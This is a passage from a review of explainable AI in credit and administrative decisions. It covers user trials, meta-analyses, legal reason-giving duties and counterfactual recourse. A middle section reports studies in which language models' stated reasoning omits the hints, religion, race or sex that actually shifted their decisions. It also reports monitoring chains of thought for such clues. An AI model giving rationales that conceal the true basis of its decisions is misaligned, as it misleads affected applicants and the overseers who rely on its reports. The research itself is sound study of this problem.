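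In the trial, people who saw how important each feature was were 16 to 18 points better at naming the most important one, which would help an applicant decide what to work on first. But seeing this did not help them understand that the algorithm's role was to flag risky applications for a human to review. Only 46% of the data-list group understood this, and the figure was 12 points lower for people who saw the rule.

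### Why people like explanations that do not help them

In the FCA trial, the people who were worst at judging the decisions were the most likely to say that they had enough information. A reader can tell whether a letter is clear and seems complete, but she cannot tell from the letter whether she has drawn the right conclusion. If nobody corrects her, a mistaken reader can feel as satisfied as a well-informed one.

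People may also react to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Dembinsky and colleagues cite van der Waa and colleagues, who noted that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining that explanation closely.

Explanations also do not always increase trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explainability with an average of 285 participants. Several reported more trust and reliance, particularly where heatmaps helped people with complicated visual tasks. Others found no increase in trust, or found that several kinds of explanation at once took more mental effort and slowed people down.

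An increase in people's trust in a model is good only if that trust is warranted, and a trust questionnaire cannot establish whether it is. Researchers can learn more by giving people a model that clearly should not be trusted.

### Detecting discrimination

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built such a model. It uses data on 20,000 people who took the American bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer, between 1991 and 1997. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everybody else will pass. Because most people pass, it is still right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

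They showed 83 people eight candidates and the model's prediction for each, and asked them to judge who would pass. The baseline group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third group saw all this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. For instance, the profiles of similar candidates concealed that the model predicted that every Black man would fail, because they gave the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions.

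People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the baseline group did (25.3 compared with 16.8) and were more satisfied with the explanation. On a seven-point scale of racial fairness, the baseline group gave the model 3.9, while both groups with more information gave it 4.8. The groups' ratings for gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 people reported a problem with race or gender. Only three people in the whole experiment identified even part of what drove the predictions, and none identified all of it.

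The experiment is small, but it shows that a company can make a discriminatory model look respectable without lying. A lender might get the same effect by adding its model's overall accuracy and some charts about the applicant to a refusal letter, even if it only meant to be helpful. The experiment does not show that an accurate feature attribution would hide discrimination. A SHAP chart of this model would attribute its decisions only to race and gender, and many people would presumably have noticed.

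Real models are also more likely to discriminate through a proxy, a feature correlated with race or sex, than to use race or sex directly. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested both cases in a loan prediction task. Explanations helped people notice unfairness only when the model used the protected feature itself. With a proxy, people needed an explicit disclosure about the bias, which worked particularly well alongside an explanation. Showing that an applicant's postcode lowered her score does little to reveal racial bias to someone who doesn't know the racial makeup of the area.

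In the same experiment, explanations made people's own decisions follow the model's bias more closely, whether or not they had noticed it. Noticing discrimination and resisting it are therefore separate outcomes, and asking participants only about fairness does not measure the second. The participants were not loan officers, and they judged applicants one at a time without seeing the whole pool, which makes unequal treatment harder to see. It is even harder for applicants to see, because each of them sees only one decision.

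*Discrimination Exposed?* (Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun, 2025) examines how reliable explanations are for this purpose. Günther and colleagues count it among the works that argue against using explanation methods where the stakes are high. A regulator could instead use the kind of direct test Krishnan recommends. In the bar exam data, a count of predicted failures by race and sex would have exposed the model at once.

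### What the meta-analyses found

The best-known meta-analysis of people working with AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), combined 370 results from 74 studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but not when the AI was better. Explanations made no clear difference.

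Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. In a typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answers in any condition. Berger and colleagues reanalysed all 74, measuring synergy in standard deviations. A positive figure means that the person and the AI together did better than either did alone.

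| | Results pooled | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This makes sense because an explanation gives people a clue about whether to believe the model, but they need feedback to learn how reliable that clue is. For instance, a loan officer might learn that the model is usually wrong when it relies heavily on a short credit history.

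The evidence is still limited, since the positive figure comes from few results and its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Learning from feedback is also hard in lending, because an officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. A lender could train its officers on old loans and reveal the outcome after each one, but it wouldn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. An applicant gets a single letter and has no chance to practice in this way.

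*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles, three times as many as an earlier meta-analysis that had reported a positive effect. Across 4,589 participants, people who had both AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help. But across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the advice improved performance little over the advice alone. Most of the benefit in the first comparison must therefore come from the advice, so a company that quotes only that comparison would overstate how much explanations help.

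Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average gain. Whether people saw feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples made no significant difference. But the experiments tested people who were choosing an answer with an AI's help. A refused loan applicant has a different task, so the result doesn't show that a lender can send applicants any type of explanation it likes.

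An average can hide cases where explanations helped. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, an experiment with radiology reports, lay people's final judgements were more likely to match an expert's when the AI's prediction came with an explanation. The effect was strong and held after the researchers allowed for whether the prediction was correct. But they measured the majority vote of several people, which tends to be more accurate than the judgement of one person reading alone, as a patient would read her own report or an applicant her own letter.

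### How many papers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract. The team read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

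Nauta and colleagues had put the share at about one in five. The two figures differ so much mainly because they cover different sets of papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a new method at leading conferences, where reviewers are likely to expect a serious evaluation. Suh and colleagues divided by every paper that mentions explainable AI or a similar term in its title or abstract, which would include papers that only apply an existing method to new data.

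They also searched for the tests much more narrowly. They looked for words such as "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not for "user study" or "participants". The abstract of the bar exam experiment mentions only a "crowdsourced study", so this search would have counted it as a paper without human testing. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers to check.

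The 0.7% is therefore a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine tests out of ten, the true figure would be only 7%. That is fair, but they do not know how many they missed. Their finding about the papers they read is more reliable. Of 237 relevant papers that mentioned human testing, 109 had not done any. Some of these had compared their explanations with labels people had made earlier. Others claimed their method was explainable by design and so needed no test.

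The quality of the tests matters as much as the number. Of the 128 papers that tested people, 13 did not report how many people they tested. Some relied on two or three experts, and many used students in place of the pilots or doctors the system was meant for. Some measured little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Such papers count as validated but provide almost no evidence of whether the explanation would help anyone.

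### People who are subject to the decisions

Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers, students or professionals, and most took the role of a model's user. Measures of reliance suit that role but not that of the refused applicant, who cannot choose whether to follow the model's advice. She needs to spot mistakes in her data, work out what would change the decision and judge whether the lender treated her fairly.

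The FCA trial tested some of this, but its participants only imagined that they had applied. They had to check the letter against an invented person's profile, whereas a real applicant would know at once that no debt collector had ever pursued her. But participants lost nothing by challenging a decision. A real challenge takes time and may seem hopeless, so the trial probably overstates how many people would make one.

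VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, studied how well lay people understand different kinds of counterfactual explanation. According to Günther and colleagues, the study found that people understand a counterfactual more easily if it gives a range of values instead of a single value. An applicant whose letter says "a balance between $14,000 and $20,000" instead of "$14,000" also learns that saving a little extra will not count against her.

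Günther and colleagues think applicants assume this anyway, as the 32-year-old in their example assumed the bank's advice would still hold two years later. They add that she might expect the bank to give similar people the same advice. Their account is plausible, but they reasoned about an imaginary applicant rather than asking real ones.

Research based on people's own questions suggests they want to know about more than the model. Schmude and colleagues interviewed people without technical training about two AI systems, one that predicts job seekers' chances of finding work and one that monitors health. Participants could ask whatever they liked and got spoken answers. Those who thought a system was risky wanted to know why anyone had decided to use it, while those who saw little risk were more interested in how it worked. The answers made participants more confident, but it was still hard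 for them to judge how much they had understood. They were considering the systems in an interview, and neither system had turned them down.

Belton and colleagues cite an earlier study by Binns and colleagues, which found that the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice less than the kind of decision the system was making. If so, some people who complain about an unexplained refusal may object to any use of a model, and a better explanation will not satisfy them.

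## Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a lender's figures into a polite letter and then answer the applicant's questions about it. The letter will probably read well whether or not it describes the decision correctly, so its value as an explanation depends on how the model came to write it. There are three common arrangements:

- A separate scoring model refuses the applicant, SHAP attributes the score to her features, and the language model puts the attributions into words. Researchers call the result a narrative.
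- The language model assesses the application itself, and the lender then asks it for a rationale.
- The language model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it gives its decision.

### Narratives of SHAP values

Narratives are the easiest to check, because the SHAP values exist separately from the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes the narrative and another extracts from it each feature's value, its rank and whether it raised or lowered the score. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back to the first model to correct.

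*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) scores narratives on the same three points and checks that they mention the three most important features. One concern is that a language model may reverse an effect that seems counterintuitive, for instance by writing that large savings raised a score when they lowered it. The language model may also mention the applicant's race or sex, which the scoring model never received.

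Narratives can be much easier to use than charts. In tests of the clinical system *NEURON* (2026), narratives scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect what people need, while raw SHAP output scored 0.558. The narratives covered 94% of the total attribution.

But a narrative can match its table and still mislead. A language model given the refused applicant's SHAP chart might write, "Your low income was the main reason, and your missed payments also counted against you." The values, signs and ranks are correct, yet having no missed payments would not have raised her score. The lender could avoid this by rerunning its scoring model with each feature changed and having the language model describe those results instead.

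### Hint tests

When the language model makes the decision itself, there is no table to compare with its explanation. The usual test is to add something to the question that should not affect the answer, and keep the cases in which it does:

acknowledgement rate = cases in which the text mentions the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in their explanations, which gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

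In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They gave the models six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or hidden data containing the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily faithful.

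*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 publicly downloadable models with the same six kinds of hint. Over 41,832 runs, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. Small differences between models mean little, because three methods of judging whether a text acknowledged the hint gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

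An applicant would normally see only the model's final answer, which is less informative than its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. The answer mentioned the hint in only about a third of them. In 55.4% of cases the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning, and in 11.8% it mentioned it in neither. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, so a lender that wants to keep the full reasoning on file may not be able to.

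### Hidden factors in loan and hiring decisions

Similar omissions occur without artificially planted hints when language models judge loan applications. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models decide 2,500 synthetic applications. Their software made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's sex. The researchers counted a factor as hidden if it shifted approvals significantly in one direction and the models cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

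| What the application indicated | Increase in approvals (percentage points) | Models with the hidden effect |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is a woman | 1.5 to 2.8 | 5 |
| The applicant is proficient in English | 2.1 to 4.8 | 3 |
| The applicant writes formally | 3.3 to 4.4 | 2 |
| The applicant belongs to an ethnic minority | 2.0 to 6.0 | 2 |
| The applicant belongs to a minority religion | 3.7 | 1 |

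In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 refused an applicant, citing his debt-to-income ratio. When the sentence about his religion was changed and his finances stayed the same, it approved him on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the ratio. Both explanations include a real figure from the file, and an officer who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

These effects are small, and about a third of those found across the loan, hiring and university admissions tasks have confidence intervals that include zero. Any single changed decision might also be due to chance, because the models answered each version only once. Models do not always hide such factors, either; Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated openly about applicants' backgrounds, sometimes adding that these were irrelevant to the loan.

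Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger effects in hiring, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. They examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared the concepts that explanations present as influential with those that actually affected the answer, and also found explanations that hid social bias.

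### When a model needs its reasoning

Karvonen and Marks suggest that a chain of thought may be more faithful on tasks the model cannot do without it. A model can screen a résumé without a chain of thought, so it can easily decide first and find a respectable justification afterwards.

The best evidence for this idea comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that the models could solve only by writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model might have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also had another model read the reasoning and judge whether the solver had used a clue. The second model identified 99.3% of the runs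 with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without.

METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's. A model that worked through the clue but wrote that it had seen the numbers in a dream would pass, because its steps were visible. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. The two sets of results are still compatible, because the clues METR copied from Anthropic's tests were so simple that models could use them without writing anything down.

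Most loan decisions probably resemble the simple clues, because a language model can judge a one-page application without written reasoning. It may need written reasoning to reconcile five years of a company's accounts, but as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, even necessary reasoning may omit something that influenced the model. For example, the applicant's religion could change the decision without appearing in the reasoning about the accounts.

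### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's answers depend on its chain of thought by changing that text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took chains of thought that had failed a hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The text had therefore contributed to those answers, although it did not mention the hint. They argue that such text is often incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short account can include everything a model computes.

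To support this, they generated many chains of thought for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was in hidden data or formatting, extra attempts hardly helped. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful text is useful to researchers, but it would not help an applicant whose only letter left out the factor that decided her case. American law would not excuse the omission.

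Sometimes a model corrects itself without writing the correction down. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct figure, 13. Anyone who followed its written steps would get a different answer.

Changing the text may also exaggerate its importance, because the model can read the altered version and simply follow it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this test with one that leaves the text alone:

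1. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a chain of invented facts to look up and had it write down each step.
2. They ran it again with one fact changed and recorded its internal activity as it wrote the affected step.
3. They inserted that activity into the original run at the same step and checked whether the final answer changed to the one the altered fact implied.

Editing the model's internal activity changed the answer as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 88.2% for editing the text. The internal method may account for part of the difference, since inserting the activity for the altered fact worked only 83% of the time. In a smaller model, internal edits had the predicted effect in 68% of cases for two-step problems and 30% for six-step ones. Both models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the task, looking up invented facts, was designed to make each step matter.

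### Whether rationales help people predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer the strongest defence of models' explanations of themselves. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Other language models then predicted the answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

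gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and chains of thought also helped. But among the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues give figures, 6% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

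The gains do not show that models have much insight into themselves. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of it came from a sensible guess that another model could make. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

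Models are also poor at stating what would change their decisions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models' counterfactuals are often either true but trivial, or misleading. A model might tell a loan applicant that she would have got the loan with ten times her income, which is true but does not tell her how much she needs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice, so one run is not enough to test an explanation.

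### Looking inside the model

Research on internal mechanisms can sometimes establish how a model reached one answer. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model used stored patterns, such as what to expect from adding a number near 36 to one near 60, alongside features that calculate the sum. When the researchers asked how it had done the addition, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

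Nobody has shown that this kind of tracing can explain a loan refusal, and easier tools have so far added little. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled concepts. A second model had to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the first model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than from reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely showed that one caused the other.

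Changing the prompt and running the model again was more informative. One model, Gemma 3 27B, misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After Karvonen and colleagues renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misdescribed it in only one of 30. A full investigation of this kind cost about one or two dollars, which a lender could easily afford for a disputed refusal.

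Researchers can also alter a model's internals rather than read them. Karvonen and Marks located the patterns that distinguish Black from white candidates and men from women, and set them to the midpoint for every candidate. This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5%, which is good evidence that those patterns had influenced the decisions. A lender could use the same method on one application to see whether the decision changes, but it would need access to the model's internals and would already have to suspect that race or sex had played a role.

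### The reasons actually relied on

Suppose a language model refused an applicant credit because of her informal writing, but its refusal letter cited her debts. The letter would not give the actual reasons for the decision, so it should fail under both American credit rules and the GDPR.

According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), administrative law similarly counts only the reasons a public authority relied on when it decided. An American agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but "may not provide new ones". A rationale that a model writes after the decision could easily break this rule, because its reasons may have played no part in the decision. A chain of thought is written before the decision, but it can still leave out the reason that mattered.

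*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a reason usually states a rule broader than the decision itself. This suggests testing a model's explanation by giving the model other cases that the stated rule covers and checking whether it follows the rule. GPT-5.2 would fail this test because it stopped applying its principle of inaction when the men and women changed places.

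Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) would exclude reasons generated by language models from administrative decisions. They discuss systems that score benefit claims by their wording, and warn that a language model could justify such a score by imitating what officials wrote about similar past claims. They argue that predicting the next word is not the same as understanding a text, so a language model cannot reliably identify the grounds for a decision. That premise is open to dispute, but their objection does not depend on it, because even a model that understood the past cases would be giving the reasons for those decisions and not for this claimant's score.

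*Potentials and challenges of large language models* is more permissive. It describes when an authority can meet its duty to give reasons with generated text, and emphasizes human oversight. The case is strongest when an official decides for her own reasons, has a model draft the letter, and corrects anything that does not match those reasons. The letter then states the reasons she relied on, so the model's reasoning does not matter.

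The situation is different if the official reads a recommendation with a persuasive rationale and signs it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving without Reasoners* (2025) notes that AI could be ideal for producing recommendations for overworked officials to rubber-stamp, and considers whether thinking is a duty they may not delegate. Jennifer Cobbe, cited in *Record Sufficiency*, suggests that the law may need a way for officials to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output.

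Arcuschin and colleagues needed thousands of paired applications to detect the effect of religion, so an applicant could not prove that effect from her own letter. A lender or regulator with access to the model could run the same kind of test.

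## From legal duties to measurable requirements

A regulator with access to a lender's model still needs a standard for testing explanations, and phrases such as "meaningful information" are too vague to be one. Counterfactuals are more specific. If a lender tells an applicant that a high income would have got her the loan, anyone who can run the model can enter a high income for her and see whether the decision changes.

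### Counterfactuals as a legal remedy

Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR did little to help people understand, contest or alter decisions, so they proposed giving counterfactuals to everyone who asks. This would cover approvals as well as refusals, even if a human took part in the decision. The idea comes from philosophy, where one proposed test of knowledge is whether a person would stop believing something if it were false. Similarly, if the lender would not have considered the applicant a bad risk had her income been high, her income explains its belief. A counterfactual can accurately explain even an unfounded belief, as in their example of someone who trusts people for being Capricorns.

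In the loan example, the counterfactual best helps the applicant find a mistake. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but Wachter and colleagues note that a company need not say which data mattered, so someone might have to check tens of thousands of records. If the applicant is told "With a high income, you would have got the loan", she knows to check the record of her income. But Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to detect racial bias.

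As advice, the sentence is incomplete. A high income raises the applicant's score to 60, but only while her debt stays low. If she finds a better-paid job and borrows to buy a car for the commute, her application becomes (1,0,0), which scores 50, and the lender refuses her again. If she has also repaired her payment history, she scores 70 and gets the loan. A clean history would gain her nothing today, but it would protect her against the effect of new debt. The smallest counterfactual omits both the need to keep her debt low and the protection a clean history would give her. Wachter and colleagues foresaw that a change of career might affect more than income, and recommended giving people several counterfactuals, including some that change more than one feature.

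The lender also has to calculate the counterfactual with the model that made the decision, because a counterfactual from a retrained model does not explain the earlier refusal. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that lenders calculate counterfactuals when they make decisions, or keep a copy of each model they have used. They also suggest an "auditing API", a software connection through which applicants or independent auditors could request counterfactuals.

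### Advice that stops working

Even complete advice can fail if the model changes before the applicant reapplies, and applicants who follow the advice may cause that change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. Its model favours people with a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. People learn about software by studying for a degree, so later models will probably keep rewarding it. But automatic tools can post to GitHub every day on someone's behalf. If many applicants used them, activity would no longer indicate skill, and the next model might ignore it.

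The degree is a cause of skill, while GitHub activity is an effect of it. Something similar could happen to the bank that told a 32-year-old to raise her balance to $14,000. Saving the money may well make her a safer borrower, but borrowing it from a relative for a week does not, and the bank sees the same balance. If enough applicants borrowed, the bank might give balances less weight in its next model and refuse people who had really saved.

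König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it still works after the lender refits its model to data that include people who followed it. They prove that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, advice can become invalid only if it involves changing an effect, or if the decision or the advice depends on an effect.

Because of the second reason, even advice to get a degree can fail. In their example, half the applicants have a degree, and a hidden trait, autonomy, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone is active on GitHub except unqualified people without a degree. The company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it rejects only people with neither a degree nor any activity, all with autonomy of 0.55 or less.

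Suppose they all get degrees. This makes those above 0.45 qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or 18% of them. Among people who already had degrees, 55% are qualified. If a fifth of the company's new data comes from people who followed the advice, the qualified share of everyone with a degree is

(0.4 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.18) / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 43%

The refitted model therefore rejects all of them, including people who had a degree from the start.

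König and colleagues also ran experiments on five kinds of artificial data and on real data about college grades. In the college test, they refitted the model with a third of the data coming from people who had followed the advice. The acceptance rate for people who followed ordinary counterfactuals fell by nearly 80%. It did not fall in any of the tests for people who received only advice that would make them better qualified. The 80% is close to a worst case, because the experiments made effects always easier to change than causes, so the ordinary method always recommended changing effects. The method König and colleagues propose also needs a causal diagram, which they acknowledge is rarely available in full, though a lender can tell without a complete one that a bank balance is easier to fake than a salary.

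Even if the model isn't retrained, advice can fail when the number of loans is limited. Suppose eight people apply, one with each possible application, and the lender has money for three loans. It lends to the people who score 80, 70 and 60. It then advises the refused applicant and another person, (0,1,1), to earn more, and both do. She now scores 60 and the other person scores 80. The top three scores are now 80, 80 and 70, so she is refused again, and so is the person who originally got a loan with 60.

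Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes that the decision-maker plan for this by choosing which rejected people to advise and what score each should aim for. The method looks for the plan that minimises

average cost to rejected people − λ · share of them who are later accepted

where λ is the value placed on success compared with effort. In tests on four real and two synthetic datasets, planning for the higher threshold made the advice much more likely to work than aiming everyone at the old one. Setting a personal target for each applicant could achieve the highest success rates, but at a higher cost. For low to medium success rates, a common target was often the better bargain.

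The method assumes that everyone follows the advice they get. It also leaves some people without advice, which might suit a university with a fixed number of places. A lender in the EU could not use it to decide who gets an explanation, because a refused applicant's right to one does not depend on how many others compete for the loan. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) also deals with competition, but trains a system to give advice that should stay valid for a set period, so that applicants can wait before reapplying.

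Wachter and colleagues suggested a simpler solution, in which the lender promises the loan to anyone who meets the stated terms by a certain date. A regulator could then count how often the lender kept its promise. The lender would sometimes have to lend to people who had met the terms without becoming safer borrowers, but that risk would give it a good reason to recommend only steps that make people more likely to repay.

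### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure which explanation methods are most likely to satisfy the AI Act. They divided what an explanation might need into seven properties in three groups:

- faithfulness, which means including no irrelevant features, omitting no relevant ones and covering the model's full rationale;
- robustness, which means staying similar for similar cases and resisting manipulation;
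- complexity, which covers brevity and level of detail.

One of the three authors, a legal expert, worked out which properties each article requires. A mandatory property has a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The team then rated ten methods on each property from 1 to 5. ChatGPT proposed the first set of ratings, and the authors changed every one of them after reviewing the research. The score for each group of properties is

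Σ λ · (rating / 5) / Σ λ

and a method's overall score is the average of its group scores. For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for brevity, so its overall score is 0.80. Methods that describe only the model as a whole are ineligible for Article 86, which concerns individual decisions.

| Provision | Who receives the information | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
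| Article 86 | the person affected | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | the deployer | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | authorities that check the technical documentation | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to find if-then rules that approximate the model. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The same calculation for Article 86 gives 0.67 for DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, and 0.40 for LIME.

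Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the rankings. The ratings affect the rankings more. DiCE has the lowest stability rating, 1, because its random search can return different counterfactuals each time. A lender with only eight possible applications could check them all and get the same answer every time. With a stability rating of 5, DiCE would score 0.84 and overtake SHAP.

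Averaging also lets a method make up for failing a mandatory requirement by scoring well on others. Anchors scores only 0.33 for robustness but ranks second for Article 86 because its rules are very short. A court that considered stability mandatory would presumably reject an unstable explanation even if it was brief.

Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP the top rating for faithfulness because of properties that Lundberg and Lee showed exact SHAP values to have. SHAP can have these properties and still be uninformative about complex models, as later proofs about what somebody can infer from those values show.

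For Article 86, the second sense matters more. Sovrano and colleagues say that SHAP lists only features that truly contribute, yet it attributes 10 points to the refused applicant's payment history, which would not have changed her score by itself. If both of SHAP's faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its overall score would fall to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. The study is useful as a checklist of questions to ask about a method, but a lender should not choose SHAP just because it ranked first.

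### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should also provide an Explanation Card, which states where the explanation holds and what people may conclude from it. The card is used to test an individual explanation rather than to rank explanation methods. A lender can run its model to check the assumptions that applicants tend to make about a counterfactual explanation, including that a larger change than the one described would also get the loan approved.

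Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The advice on the card for an applicant without savings is to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice remains valid if she saves more, but not if she opens a checking account. Her housing does not affect the advice, but a new job or more dependants might. Applicants under the age of 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings get the same advice.

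A card for the refused applicant could read: "You would get the loan if your income were high and your debt stayed low. If your payment history were also clean, your debt would not matter. A clean payment history alone would not get you the loan." This answers most of the questions that the single counterfactual did not.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region, around either the applicant's current details or the suggested ones, in which the advice holds. The region might be too small to be useful, but the card would show that. An inspector could test the lender's claim by running random applications from the region through the model. If 300 in a row confirm the claim, the inspector can be 95% confident that it is wrong for at most about 1% of the region.

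They also designed a SHAP card for doctors who use a model to predict heart disease. It plots the SHAP values for age of the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient. Two lines show the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk when the model is rerun for those 50 patients at other ages. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. In one of their cases, the SHAP values seemed to show that risk rises with age, but the patient's predicted risk fell. Most of the useful information on the card comes from the reruns, so a doctor who only wants to know how age affects the prediction could do without the SHAP values.

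Nobody has yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The FCA trial gives some reason for caution, because people who saw the exact decision rule were worse at recognising bad decisions. A card might similarly lead an applicant to check whether she meets the lender's conditions without asking whether they are fair. The card also describes only the current model, so she could meet every condition and still be refused by the next model, unless the lender had promised to honour the card.

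### When the lender chooses the explanation

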